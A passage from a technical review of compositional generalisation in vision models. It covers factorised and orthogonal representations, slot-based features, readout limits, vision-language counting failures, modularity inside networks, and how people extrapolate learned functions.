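Brady and colleagues list several limits besides their theory's trouble with occlusion and shadows. The decoder in their experiments only approximates the required form, because enforcing it exactly does not scale. They also tested only rendered scenes, because a proper composition test requires knowing every factor, and photographs don't come with that information.

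The usual argument for encoders is about which features a model learns, and it does not contradict the asymmetry. Joint-embedding methods such as I-JEPA hide part of an image and predict its representation instead of its pixels. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) supports this choice by citing a 2024 analysis in which Balestriero and LeCun found that learning by reconstruction can produce features uninformative for perception. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) likewise states that models trained to predict pixels or patches typically learn less abstract features.

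Both sides could be right, because a decoder may combine its slots correctly and still devote most of its capacity to pixels that don't matter for recognition. Search has the same weakness because it minimises pixel error, which small details such as a heart's notch barely affect.

Using slots can also lower accuracy. In *Lost in the Slots* (2026), a language model answered questions about images from either the full grid of DINOv2 features or a small set of slots. On questions about attributes and relations, it scored 61.9 per cent with the full grid and 53.7 to 54.5 per cent with three slot methods. The researchers suggest that compressing a scene into a few slots removes the context needed to answer questions about how objects relate.

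## Do large pretrained vision models keep factors apart?

Large pretrained vision models store different factors in partly separate directions, and the models with the clearest separation also do best on new combinations. Nearly all the evidence comes from familiar values, so we can't tell from it what happens when one factor leaves its training range. Large-scale pretraining helped with new pairings of animal and background, and ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D. However, accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how a model arranges the factors.

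### More images or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh show in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that most pairings of nouns and adjectives never occur even in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They tested whether more data can make up for the missing combinations.

Their experiments use two labelled factors with n values each and train on m combinations per value. With n = 4 and m = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. Other properties, such as position or background, also vary but are not labelled. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch must then predict both values in images of the missing combinations. The researchers kept the version of the network that did best on the test images, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

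With n = 3 and m = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 per cent. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. This resembles partial modularity, although here both values had appeared in training and only their combination was new. A likely reason is that the missing combinations make the two factors correlated in training, so a network can use the easier one to help predict the other.

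Quadrupling the number of training images still left losses of 60 to 80 per cent. However, that comparison used n = 3 and m = 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape. This design almost guarantees the result, because if every red object in training is a square, more red squares cannot teach a network whether the label "square" refers to colour or shape.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* gives better evidence that variety matters more than quantity. Its training covered many more combinations, and nearly all its models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from a set with half as many kinds of object. Sethi and colleagues' image generators also improved more with new combinations than with extra images of old ones.

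Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations rose with both n and m. When they raised n, they left out one combination per value, so the share of combinations missing from training fell from a third at n = 3 to a tenth at n = 10. Some of the benefit of having more values may therefore come from training on a larger share of the combinations.

Coverage also changed the networks' internal representations. Linear factorisation means that the representation is a sum of one vector per factor value:

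z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b).

The researchers measured how much of the variation in the representation such a sum explains. They also trained a linear readout on all the combinations to check whether the representation contained the factors at all.

| Combinations in training | Readout trained on all combinations | Linear factorisation | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
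| 25–75% | about 100% | partial | 60–80% |
| over 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the representation contains both factors, but the network still gets many new combinations wrong. A readout trained on every combination can recover a factor even when one trained on only some of them would fail on the rest.

### How a sum fills the gaps

If the representation is an exact sum, the arithmetic that predicted missing images for additive generators also works on representations. Suppose n = 3 and training lacks the combination (1, 3). Then

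z(1, 3) = z(1, 2) − z(2, 2) + z(2, 3),

because v(2) and u(2) cancel. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough for any n. Their 2n training combinations form a closed chain in which each shares one value with the next, so one can work out every factor's vectors up to a shift that makes no difference. For n = 10, 20 combinations determine the other 80.

The theorem also assumes that the vectors are as independent as possible, spanning 2n − 1 dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that this becomes unrealistic as the number of values grows. Small departures from an exact sum can accumulate along the chain. For example, reaching (1, 4) from (1, 2) takes five training representations, each with its own error.

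To see how close pretrained models come to this ideal, the researchers estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. They tested two ResNet-50s, one pretrained on ImageNet labels and one with DINO, which learns from images without labels. They also tested DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one factor, but no model was perfect on every factor. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation.

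### What must hold if composition always works?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the other end. They assume that a model handles every new combination and ask what its representation must then look like. The encoder stays fixed while one trains readouts on different permitted subsets of the combinations. They require three properties:

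- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some point in the representation space that the readout assigns to it.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any permitted subset is correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

The main theorem covers k factors with two values each, linear readouts, and training by gradient descent with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The permitted subsets can be all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the total. They can also be much smaller, with one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. Under these conditions, the three properties imply linear factorisation, with the changes in different factors at right angles to one another.

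An example with two factors, size and shape, is enough to follow the proof. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, this kind of training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest images on each side. Suppose the training images are a small square, a large square and a small heart. The large square is the only large image, so it is the nearest large image to the size boundary. On a scale where the nearest large and small images score +1 and −1, the large square therefore scores +1.

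Another permitted subset has the large heart as its only large image, so the large heart scores +1 there. Stability makes the size readout the same in both cases. The same argument applies to the other images, so every large image scores +1 and every small one −1, whatever its shape. Changing the shape therefore moves the representation at right angles to the size readout's weights.

Those weights point along the shortest line between the large and small groups. Because the scores are equal, this line joins two images that differ only in size, and it has the same length and direction for squares and hearts. Changing the size therefore adds the same vector to either shape, which is linear factorisation. This vector is parallel to the size readout, so it is perpendicular to the change in shape.

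Generalisation can fail when the effects of the factors add but are not at right angles. For example, suppose the small square is at (0, 0), enlarging a shape adds (2, 0), and changing a square to a heart adds (1.5, 1). The training data omits the small heart.

| Image | Position | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| small square | (0, 0) | yes |
| large square | (2, 0) | yes |
| large heart | (3.5, 1) | yes |
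| small heart | (1.5, 1) | no |

The widest-margin boundary for size runs halfway between the two squares, where the first coordinate is 1. The small heart lies on the large side, so the readout classifies it as large. If changing to a heart added (0, 1) instead, the small heart would be at (0, 1) and the readout would correctly classify it as small.

The converse also holds under the same conditions, so a sum with right angles guarantees all three properties. But the researchers call exact stability an idealisation. They construct representations without it that linear readouts classify perfectly, even though a sum explains only about a third of the variation. The theorem also assumes that the readout is retrained on many subsets, while developers normally train an encoder once on one dataset.

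### How many dimensions do the factors need?

Uselis and colleagues also proved that a representation needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to classify k factors correctly in every combination. For example, three factors with two values each have eight combinations. In two dimensions, each factor's readout divides the plane with a line, and three lines create at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few.

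More values per factor do not raise this minimum. One coordinate, c, can hold any number of sizes if the readout gives size j the score

2jc − j² = c² − (j − c)²,

which is highest when j equals c. For c = 3, sizes 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Pretrained encoders typically have hundreds of dimensions and the test datasets have four to seven factors, so the bound leaves plenty of room.

### How separate are the factors in real encoders?

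Uselis and colleagues measured the predicted structure in the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captioned images, and in the DINO family. They used versions of dSprites and MPI3D, and a set of rendered animals from *PUG*. They calculated the vector for each factor value by averaging the representations of all images with that value. They then kept only the part of the representation that linear readouts use and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score.

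| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by a sum (R²) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 | 1 |
| Similarity of directions for different factors | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Similarity of directions within a factor | 0.53–0.55 | not given | no requirement |

The similarities are average absolute cosines, so 0 means a right angle. Every pretrained encoder had a higher R² than the untrained one on the same dataset, but a sum still left roughly half of the variation unexplained. The rest was spread over many directions and had no simple pattern that a better formula might capture.

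Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The factors' cosines are also close to zero but larger than this, so the factors overlap more than unrelated directions would. They still overlap much less than in the untrained encoder, which suggests that training reduces the overlap.

Encoders with a higher R² also classified new combinations more accurately. This held whether the readouts were trained on 0.1 or 99.9 per cent of the combinations, though the relationship flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. It also held when the researchers used captions as readouts, comparing an image with phrases such as "a picture of a large object". But the two measures are not fully independent, because the R² covers test combinations as well as training ones, and in the main experiments it depends on the same readouts that determine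 the accuracy.

Size and vertical position followed nearly straight paths in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, while orientation followed a curve. One or two dimensions usually captured 95 per cent of the variation in an ordered factor. This low dimensionality suits the one-coordinate readout above but conflicts with the 2025 theorem's assumption that the vectors for n values are nearly all independent.

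### What right angles imply beyond the range

Orthogonality offers a simple explanation of why an unshifted factor might survive. Suppose a shape readout has weights w of length 1, and a growing heart moves the representation a distance t in the direction v, also of length 1. The shape score changes by

t(w · v) = t cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v. At a right angle, the score does not change however far size moves. At a cosine of 0.1, a move of length 3 changes it by 0.3. If the heart began one unit from the boundary with another shape, the reading would stay correct up to a distance of at least 10. This predicts partial modularity near the training range and possible errors in shape farther out, without any sudden breakdown.

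The measured cosines can't simply be substituted for θ, because they compare the directions of two factors, while θ compares one factor's direction with another's readout. A well-chosen readout can avoid a leak that the cosine between factors would suggest. In the example with the missing small heart, the size and shape directions have a cosine of 0.83, but a size readout with weights (1, −1.5) ignores shape completely.

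Experiments are needed to test whether changing an image to an unseen size moves its representation only along the size direction. The nearly straight path covers only the six sizes in dSprites and may bend beyond them. It is also an average over many images, and an additive model explains only about half of the variation. Enlarging one particular heart may therefore move its representation in other directions too, including some that affect the shape score.

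A readout can get size wrong even when the path is perfectly straight. Suppose the readout is trained on sizes 1, 2 and 3 and scores each size j as 2jc − j², and the encoder extrapolates perfectly, placing a new heart of size 5 at c = 5. The scores are then 9, 16 and 21, and the readout clamps to 3 because it has no output for 5. Partial modularity in a frozen model may therefore come from the readout, even if the representation has no such limit.

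Uselis and colleagues tested only new combinations, so their results cannot show whether other factors can still be read when one leaves its training range. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) likewise includes a checkerboard test on frozen encoders, which withholds half the combinations of two factors from training but keeps every value of each factor.

### Do slots separate factors better?

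*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* compares two ways of passing a pretrained model's features to a network that answers questions. The dense version passes on one vector for each image patch (256 for DINOv2), while the object-centric version compresses these vectors into seven slots.

Each possible object is a combination of properties such as shape, size and material, and the researchers reserved 20 per cent of these objects for testing. For two of the three kinds of scene, the easy training set covered 80 per cent of the objects and the hard one 20 per cent. For the third, Super-CLEVR, they covered 10 and 1 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the new combinations with DINOv2 features.

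| Scenes and training set | Dense, small network | Slots, small network | Dense, large network | Slots, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

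Slots helped most when the answering network was small. With the larger network, the two versions were within 0.4 percentage points of each other on all the hard sets.

Dense features also take more computation to process, so the researchers compared accuracy at equal amounts of computation. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the dense version matched the slots with 1.5 times as much computation and was 3.5 points ahead with three times as much. On the hard set, it was still behind with three times as much. Shrinking the dense features to seven vectors with an attention layer generally worked less well than using slots, so smaller size alone does not explain the slots' advantage.

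The answering network caused some of the errors too. When the researchers gave it the true properties of every object, it was almost perfect on new combinations after training on the easy CLEVRTex set, but only approached 80 per cent after training on the hard one. Separating objects is also different from separating factors, since one slot holds an object's shape, size and material together. These experiments do not measure whether those properties occupy separate directions within the slot.

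### Can a better readout recover new combinations?

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, kept DINOv3 and SigLIP2 frozen and changed the readout. Each example is an image before and after an edit. The readout takes the difference between the two images' patch features and must predict both the edited region and the kind of edit. Three regions and three edits make nine combinations, and each test withholds one from training. On Shapes3D, for example, training might include stripes on the wall and a new hue on the floor, but never stripes on the floor.

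Their structured readout scores region s and edit o as

E(s, o) = A(s) · π(s, o),

where A measures how much the features changed in that region and π is the probability of each kind of edit there. In one version, the readout knows which training labels share a region or an edit. In the other, it gets eight unrelated labels and has to work out the grid. The table gives accuracy on the withheld combination with DINOv3, where guessing would score 0.111.

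| Readout | Shapes3D | COCO photographs | MuJoCo renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, known grid | 0.874 | 0.799 | 0.452 |
| Structured, learned grid | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.569 |
| Ordinary attention readout | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary two-layer network | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

The ordinary readouts learned from separate labels for region and edit, but still mostly scored at or below chance. They may have learned that the region and edit in the missing combination never occur together. Frozen features can therefore contain enough information to identify a new combination even when a standard readout fails to use it.

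Much of the performance comes from the readout's structure. On the photographs, the same structure with a known grid scored 0.573 on features from an untrained network and 0.503 on raw pixels. It scored 0.799 on DINOv3 features, so pretraining also contributed substantially.

On MuJoCo, a physics simulator, accuracy depended on the edit. With the grid known, it was at least 0.992 for stripes, which the researchers pasted onto the finished picture, but between 0.09 and 0.275 for hue changes, which altered the object's material before rendering. SigLIP2 showed the same split. The study also found that lenient scoring can hide such failures. The learned-grid score for DINOv3 on MuJoCo was 0.790 when two kinds of edit could share one output, and 0.569 when they could not.

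### Vision-language models beyond the usual range

No published test appears to move a single factor beyond a current vision-language model's usual range and score the other factors separately. Such a test is hard to design for a model trained on web images because the range of sizes or positions in its training data is usually unknown.

The closest result is a controlled counting experiment in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where the visual training examples went up to a count of 49. The model could count characters in text perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on images fell almost to zero above 49. A linear readout of its internal state still recovered the true count, so the representation extrapolated even though the model's answers, like the clamping readout in the example above, did not. The experiment scored only the count, so it doesn't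 show whether the model still read the other properties of these images correctly.

The failure began at a count of 50, only about 2 per cent of the training range's width beyond its edge. Sethi and colleagues' image generators drew every requested size correctly at the tested distances, which went up to a sixth of the width of their training range. The two systems do different tasks, but the comparison suggests that distance from the training data alone does not explain the collapse in counting.

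Models also miscount when the number is familiar but unusual for the object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals correctly only 2.12 per cent of the time. About 94 per cent of the wrong answers gave the animal's normal number. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent.

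These test composition, since "rabbit" and "four" are both familiar. In *CounterCount*, most wrong answers were again the usual number, although the models' internal activity contained some of the evidence for the right one. Gavrikov and colleagues found that models attended less to the counted parts when they gave these biased answers.

*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models on images with more objects and longer chains of visual steps than in training. Current vision and vision-language models failed to extrapolate. The paper attributes this to processing the whole image at once and learning shortcuts that fail in more complex scenes. Models that processed one small region at a time generalised.

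## Does partial modularity show that a model has learned the mechanism?

Partial modularity shows that a model can read one factor correctly while another takes unfamiliar values, but not that the model has learned how either factor produces the image. Learning the mechanism would mean inverting the generator g everywhere, so that the model f satisfies f(g(y)) = y for every setting y of the factors. A perfect score on the random split shows only that f inverts g on and around the training settings.

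Schott and colleagues therefore use correct generalisation as a necessary test, as three earlier studies had proposed. A model that has learned the complete inverse must pass on every split, so a single failure shows that the model has not learned it. Passing does not prove that it has, because a cruder rule, such as reading the floor and wall colours of Shapes3D from fixed spots in the image, can give the same answers.

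### Independent causal mechanisms

The idea that a mechanism should stay the same when others change comes from research on causality. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) state it as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates data consists of self-contained modules, each a rule by which causes produce an effect. Changing one module does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

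Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the countries, but altitude lowers temperature in nearly the same way in both, so a model of that effect learned in one country also works in the other. A model that predicts altitude from temperature may not. Suppose a temperature suggests an altitude of 1 km, but so imprecisely that the best estimate is halfway between 1 km and the country's average altitude. If the averages are 0.5 and 1.5 km, the same temperature gives an estimate of 0.75 km in one country and 1.25 km in the other.

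Reading factors from an image is also a backward inference. If the image determines the factors exactly, the true inverse doesn't depend on how often each size occurs. But training doesn't force a network to learn that inverse. The network may instead learn which sizes and positions tend to occur together.

The principle doesn't guarantee that each factor has its own mechanism, either. Size and position jointly produce one image, so in a causal model the rule for generating the image from them is a single module. Splitting that rule into a part for size and a part for position requires another assumption, such as additivity.

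In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) obtained separate modules by treating each transformation of an image as its own mechanism. They altered handwritten digits in ten ways: shifts by four pixels in eight directions, inverted contrast, and added noise. Ten small networks, called experts, then competed to undo the changes, without labels for which change each digit had undergone. Another network scored how closely each expert's output resembled a clean digit, and only the expert with the best score trained on that image. The experts came to specialise, and after training on digits alone, they could also undo the changes on handwritten characters from other alphabets.

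These experts had learned something about shifting that doesn't depend on what the image shows. But every shift in training was by four pixels. If an expert moves each image back by exactly four pixels, a digit shifted by six would end up two pixels out of place.

### Ignoring, recombining and continuing

A complete inverse would give a model three abilities that can also occur separately.

| Ability | Test |
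|---|---|
| Ignoring a change in another factor | Read the position of a heart of unseen size |
| Recombining familiar values | Read the size and position of a large heart on the right, after training on large hearts elsewhere and smaller hearts on the right |
| Continuing a factor past its range | Read the size of a heart larger than any in training |

Partial modularity shows that a model can ignore the shifted factor when predicting the others. By definition, the model fails to extrapolate the shifted factor itself. Partial modularity also gives no evidence about whether the model can combine familiar values in new ways, because the extrapolation split includes every combination of those values in training.

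A very simple model can ignore size when it reads position, yet be unable to recombine or continue. It takes the centre of the lit pixels as the position, then finds the training heart at that position most like the test image and outputs its size. After training on small and medium hearts everywhere, it gets a large heart's position right but labels it medium, so it can't continue to a new size. It can't recombine a known size with a known position either. If the training set lacks only the large hearts on the right, the model labels those medium too, even though the training set includes large hearts elsewhere. The linear readout of bars, by contrast, could continue without ignoring, since it got a new length right but the centre wrong.

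For real networks, recombining familiar values may be harder than ignoring an unfamiliar one. When some combinations are missing from training, the familiar values are correlated and a network can learn to link them, but it has had no chance to link an unseen size with any position. This would explain how a network can read position correctly at a new size and still misread a familiar shape at a familiar position if it never saw the two together.

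If a model can still read position correctly when size leaves the training range, that does rule out some explanations of how it reads position. For example, a model that took a heart's left edge as its position would misread position as soon as the hearts grew. So partial modularity is some evidence of which image features the model uses to read position, but very little evidence of what it has learned about size.

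### How much of the mechanism must a model learn?

Schott and colleagues conclude from the low interpolation and extrapolation scores on dSprites and MPI3D that no model learned to invert the generator, even though the models were fairly modular. This follows if learning the mechanism means having the complete inverse, but it does not establish what the models learned instead.

Montero and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate parts of the image with factors but form no causal model of how the factors act together. This fits the wrong-shape reconstructions well but is harder to reconcile with Sethi and colleagues' image generators, which combined position and shape perfectly once training covered 75 per cent of the combinations. Accuracy alone can't show whether those generators had learned how the two factors interact or whether association gives the right answer when few combinations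 are missing.

A third position is that a model can know a mechanism over a limited range. A spring stretches in proportion to its load only up to a point, but someone who has tested it with light weights has still learned how it behaves under them. Schölkopf and colleagues give this view some support by arguing that a causal model should specify which interventions it covers. The theory of extrapolation also supports it, because the training images alone don't determine what happens beyond their range.

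But a lookup table of the training images is also correct over a limited range. To show that it has learned the mechanism, a model must also handle values and combinations within that range that were missing from its training data. On dSprites and MPI3D, the models in the benchmark mispredicted a factor whose value lay between training values. On Shapes3D, they predicted both the withheld factor and the others almost as well as on the random split, so the claim of limited knowledge is much more plausible there. Even for Shapes3D, Schott and colleagues point to the simpler explanation that most of the factors are colours. A colour between two familiar ones changes the values of the same pixels, whereas a new position changes which pixels matter.

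### Is it fair to ask for values that never occurred as labels?

A network whose training labels stop at 0.78 was never trained to output 0.9. One could argue that its failure to do so comes from the labels and has little to do with how well it extracts information from images.

Several results suggest that the limited range of training labels doesn't explain every failure. A readout given the true factors was trained on the same limited range and still extrapolated almost perfectly. The models also failed to interpolate on dSprites and MPI3D, although interpolation requires no output outside the training range. Montero and colleagues' supervised encoders misplaced squares that were on the right, even though training had included the labels for "square" and for every position on the right.

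The objection is stronger for classifiers, which have no output for a label absent from training. It also applies to some extent to networks that predict numbers, because the scale of the labels is partly a convention. Someone could number four sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and call the next one either 5 or 10, and the training images would not show which. A network might therefore detect that a heart is unusually large and still predict the wrong number. However, ambiguity in the scale should make networks overshoot as well as undershoot, and the models in the benchmark rarely overshot.

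### Modular outputs and modular internals

A network can give modular outputs without having separate parts inside. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, describe how this happens in a network that should compute one output from one input:

y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g₁(x₂, x₃, x₄).

The irrelevant inputs enter through g₁, but their contributions cancel, so g₁ is zero on the training data. For example, a network might compute x₁ as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂. Noise inside the network disrupts the cancellation, and an unfamiliar value could do the same. If the unit that carries x₂ levels off at 1 but the unit that carries x₁ + x₂ does not, then at x₂ = 1.5 the output is 0.5 too high.

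Qian and colleagues trained small networks to compute four separate functions of four inputs. Ordinary training produced mixed connections, but the networks developed four separate pathways when the researchers added either noise that grew with each unit's activity or a penalty that imitates such noise. Finding the separation takes a lot of data, because the network needs nearby examples in every direction to establish that an input has no effect. The researchers estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as D·mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed along one dimension. If m is 10, going from one input to four multiplies the number of examples by 4,000.

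Other studies look for modules in networks after ordinary training. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a network's weights and learn a mask that keeps only those needed for a chosen task. In one experiment, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Removing the weights selected for a + b reduced accuracy to 20 per cent on that sum but left it at 94 per cent on c + d. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights.

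This shows that specialised parts need not implement a general rule. The network computes the two sums without interference, but it doesn't reuse what it learns about one for the other. An image network could likewise use different weights to recognise squares on the left and squares on the right. Csordás and colleagues found something close to this on a language task, where networks used specific weights for particular combinations of commands that follow the same rules. However, choosing which weights to delete is itself a form of training, so a mask fitted to a few commands may discard a general rule that the full network had.

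Schott and colleagues present their results as partly contradicting criticism of this kind, but the two findings are compatible because one concerns outputs and the other the reuse of weights. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the wider evidence on functional modules mixed, since later work found that language and vision models often divide tasks among subnetworks.

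Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define modules from the strength of the connections alone. They divide the neurons into 12 groups and add up, over the groups,

(weight of connections leaving the group) / (total connection weight of its neurons).

Each internal connection counts twice in the total, once for each of its neurons. A group with internal connections of total weight 9 and outgoing connections of weight 2 therefore contributes 2/(18 + 2) = 0.1. A low sum means the groups are well separated. The researchers compare each network with copies whose weights they have shuffled, to check that the grouping isn't a side effect of a few strong weights.

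Large networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks that had to add the two digits were more clustered than networks that always saw two digits of the same class. This suggests that clusters partly reflect how a task divides into parts. But the measure uses no images or outputs, so a cluster need not correspond to a factor. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by disabling clusters and comparing the effects with those of disabling random groups of neurons.

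Schott and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, modularity in the outputs did not correlate with this kind of clustering. There is good reason to expect this, because modules can exist without lining up with single neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the mixed coordinates used earlier, a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2. Both respond to size and position, so disabling either one damages both readings. But the sum a + b depends only on size, and removing that direction leaves position intact.

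Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden modules first in groups of neurons, then in rotated directions, and finally in directions that need not be at right angles. They studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, and pretrained vision models, where they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. The table gives results for a recurrent network in which earlier work had found no modules, and for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

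| Parts allowed | Recurrent network: selective damage | Swin-Base: style ratio | Swin-Base: content ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotated directions | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear directions | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The first measure is higher when removing each part harms its own task but not the other. The ratios compare how often an image's nearest neighbours in the matching part share its style, or its content, with how often its nearest neighbours in the other part do, so 1 means no separation. Most of the vision models followed the same pattern. ResNets were the main exception, because none of the searches retrieved style well.

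Saha and colleagues provide causal evidence for the recurrent networks, since they removed each part and measured the damage. They compared neighbours in the vision models but didn't test whether removing the content directions impairs recognition. They also leave open the consequences for generalisation. A direction that separates size from position on familiar images might not do so on a heart of unseen size.

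### Does it help to build the modules in?

If training rarely finds separate modules, a designer can supply them. Qian and colleagues compared a network that processes two inputs separately before combining them with two networks that mix the inputs from the start. The target was

exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)),

and training included only points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. The separated network was usually almost as accurate on points with opposite signs, while the other two were much worse. The researchers describe this as generalising far outside the training data. In the terms used here it is recombination, because every value of each input occurred in training.

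Even so, about two or three in 20 networks with separate modules learned a wrong rule that fits the training data as well as the correct one. One version is exp(−2|u(x₁) + u(x₂)|), where u(x) is x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. This equals the target when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. But at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the squares cancel and the rule gives 1 instead of the correct 0.37.

*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) compares built-in modules with training for invariance, which directly encourages a model to ignore a factor. It uses six image corruptions, such as blur, noise and rotation by 90 degrees. The training images had at most one corruption, while the test images had two to six, in 160 different sequences. This tests composition if we treat each corruption as a factor that is present or absent.

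The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten characters, everyday objects or faces. One group had ordinary training. A second had an added objective that made the network's representations of the same picture under different corruptions more similar. The third had a separate module for each corruption, which learned to undo it inside the network, and at test time the researchers applied the modules for whichever corruptions were present.

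All three approaches did well on single corruptions. On combinations, the invariance objective gave only small improvements, and networks without modules rarely beat chance when there were five or six corruptions. The modular networks had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison. For handwritten characters, the similarity of a network's neural responses to the single corruptions did not predict its accuracy on combinations, and the same was mostly true for the other datasets. A network can therefore learn to ignore each corruption on its own and still fail when they occur together.

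The comparison favours the modular networks, because they were given the corruptions present in each test image and the other networks were not. The main results also come from a single random seed, which the researchers chose from three as the most instructive. With another seed, the modular networks did substantially worse on faces, mainly because the modules ended up in different layers. The evidence against invariance is also incomplete, because the added objective raised measured invariance only slightly.

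### How people continue a learned pattern

People don't always continue a pattern past its range either. In *Function estimation*, participants learned a quadratic relationship between two quantities from examples. Outside the range they had seen, some continued along the parabola, while others gave answers close to the one they had learned for the nearest training value, much like a network that clamps. In *Mapping Shape to Visuomotor Mapping*, participants learned to match movements to shapes that varied in spikiness, and the first experiments gave little evidence that they extrapolated linearly.

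There may be several reasonable ways to continue a V-shaped relationship, all consistent with the training examples. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, participants trained on inputs from 80 to 120, with the point of the V at 100, and were tested up to 150. If the output rises by 1 for each step away from 100, then at an input of 140, continuing the V gives 40 above the lowest point, while repeating the answer for 120 gives 20. Some people are known to continue such a pattern as a zigzag, and a zigzag that turned at 120 would return to the lowest point at 140.

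People who do continue a pattern seem to rely on expectations about which patterns are likely. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* found that polynomials of the correct degree or higher best described people's answers in the test regions. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), a model adapted to realistic problems matched people's drawn curves more closely than a comparison model did, both between and beyond the data points. Built-in expectations also help networks. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports that networks able to choose among several activation functions extrapolated polynomials more accurately than ReLU networks did.

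These experiments show that people clamp too, not just neural networks. But they involve only one input and one response, so they don't test whether someone who misjudges an unfamiliar size would still judge the object's other properties correctly.
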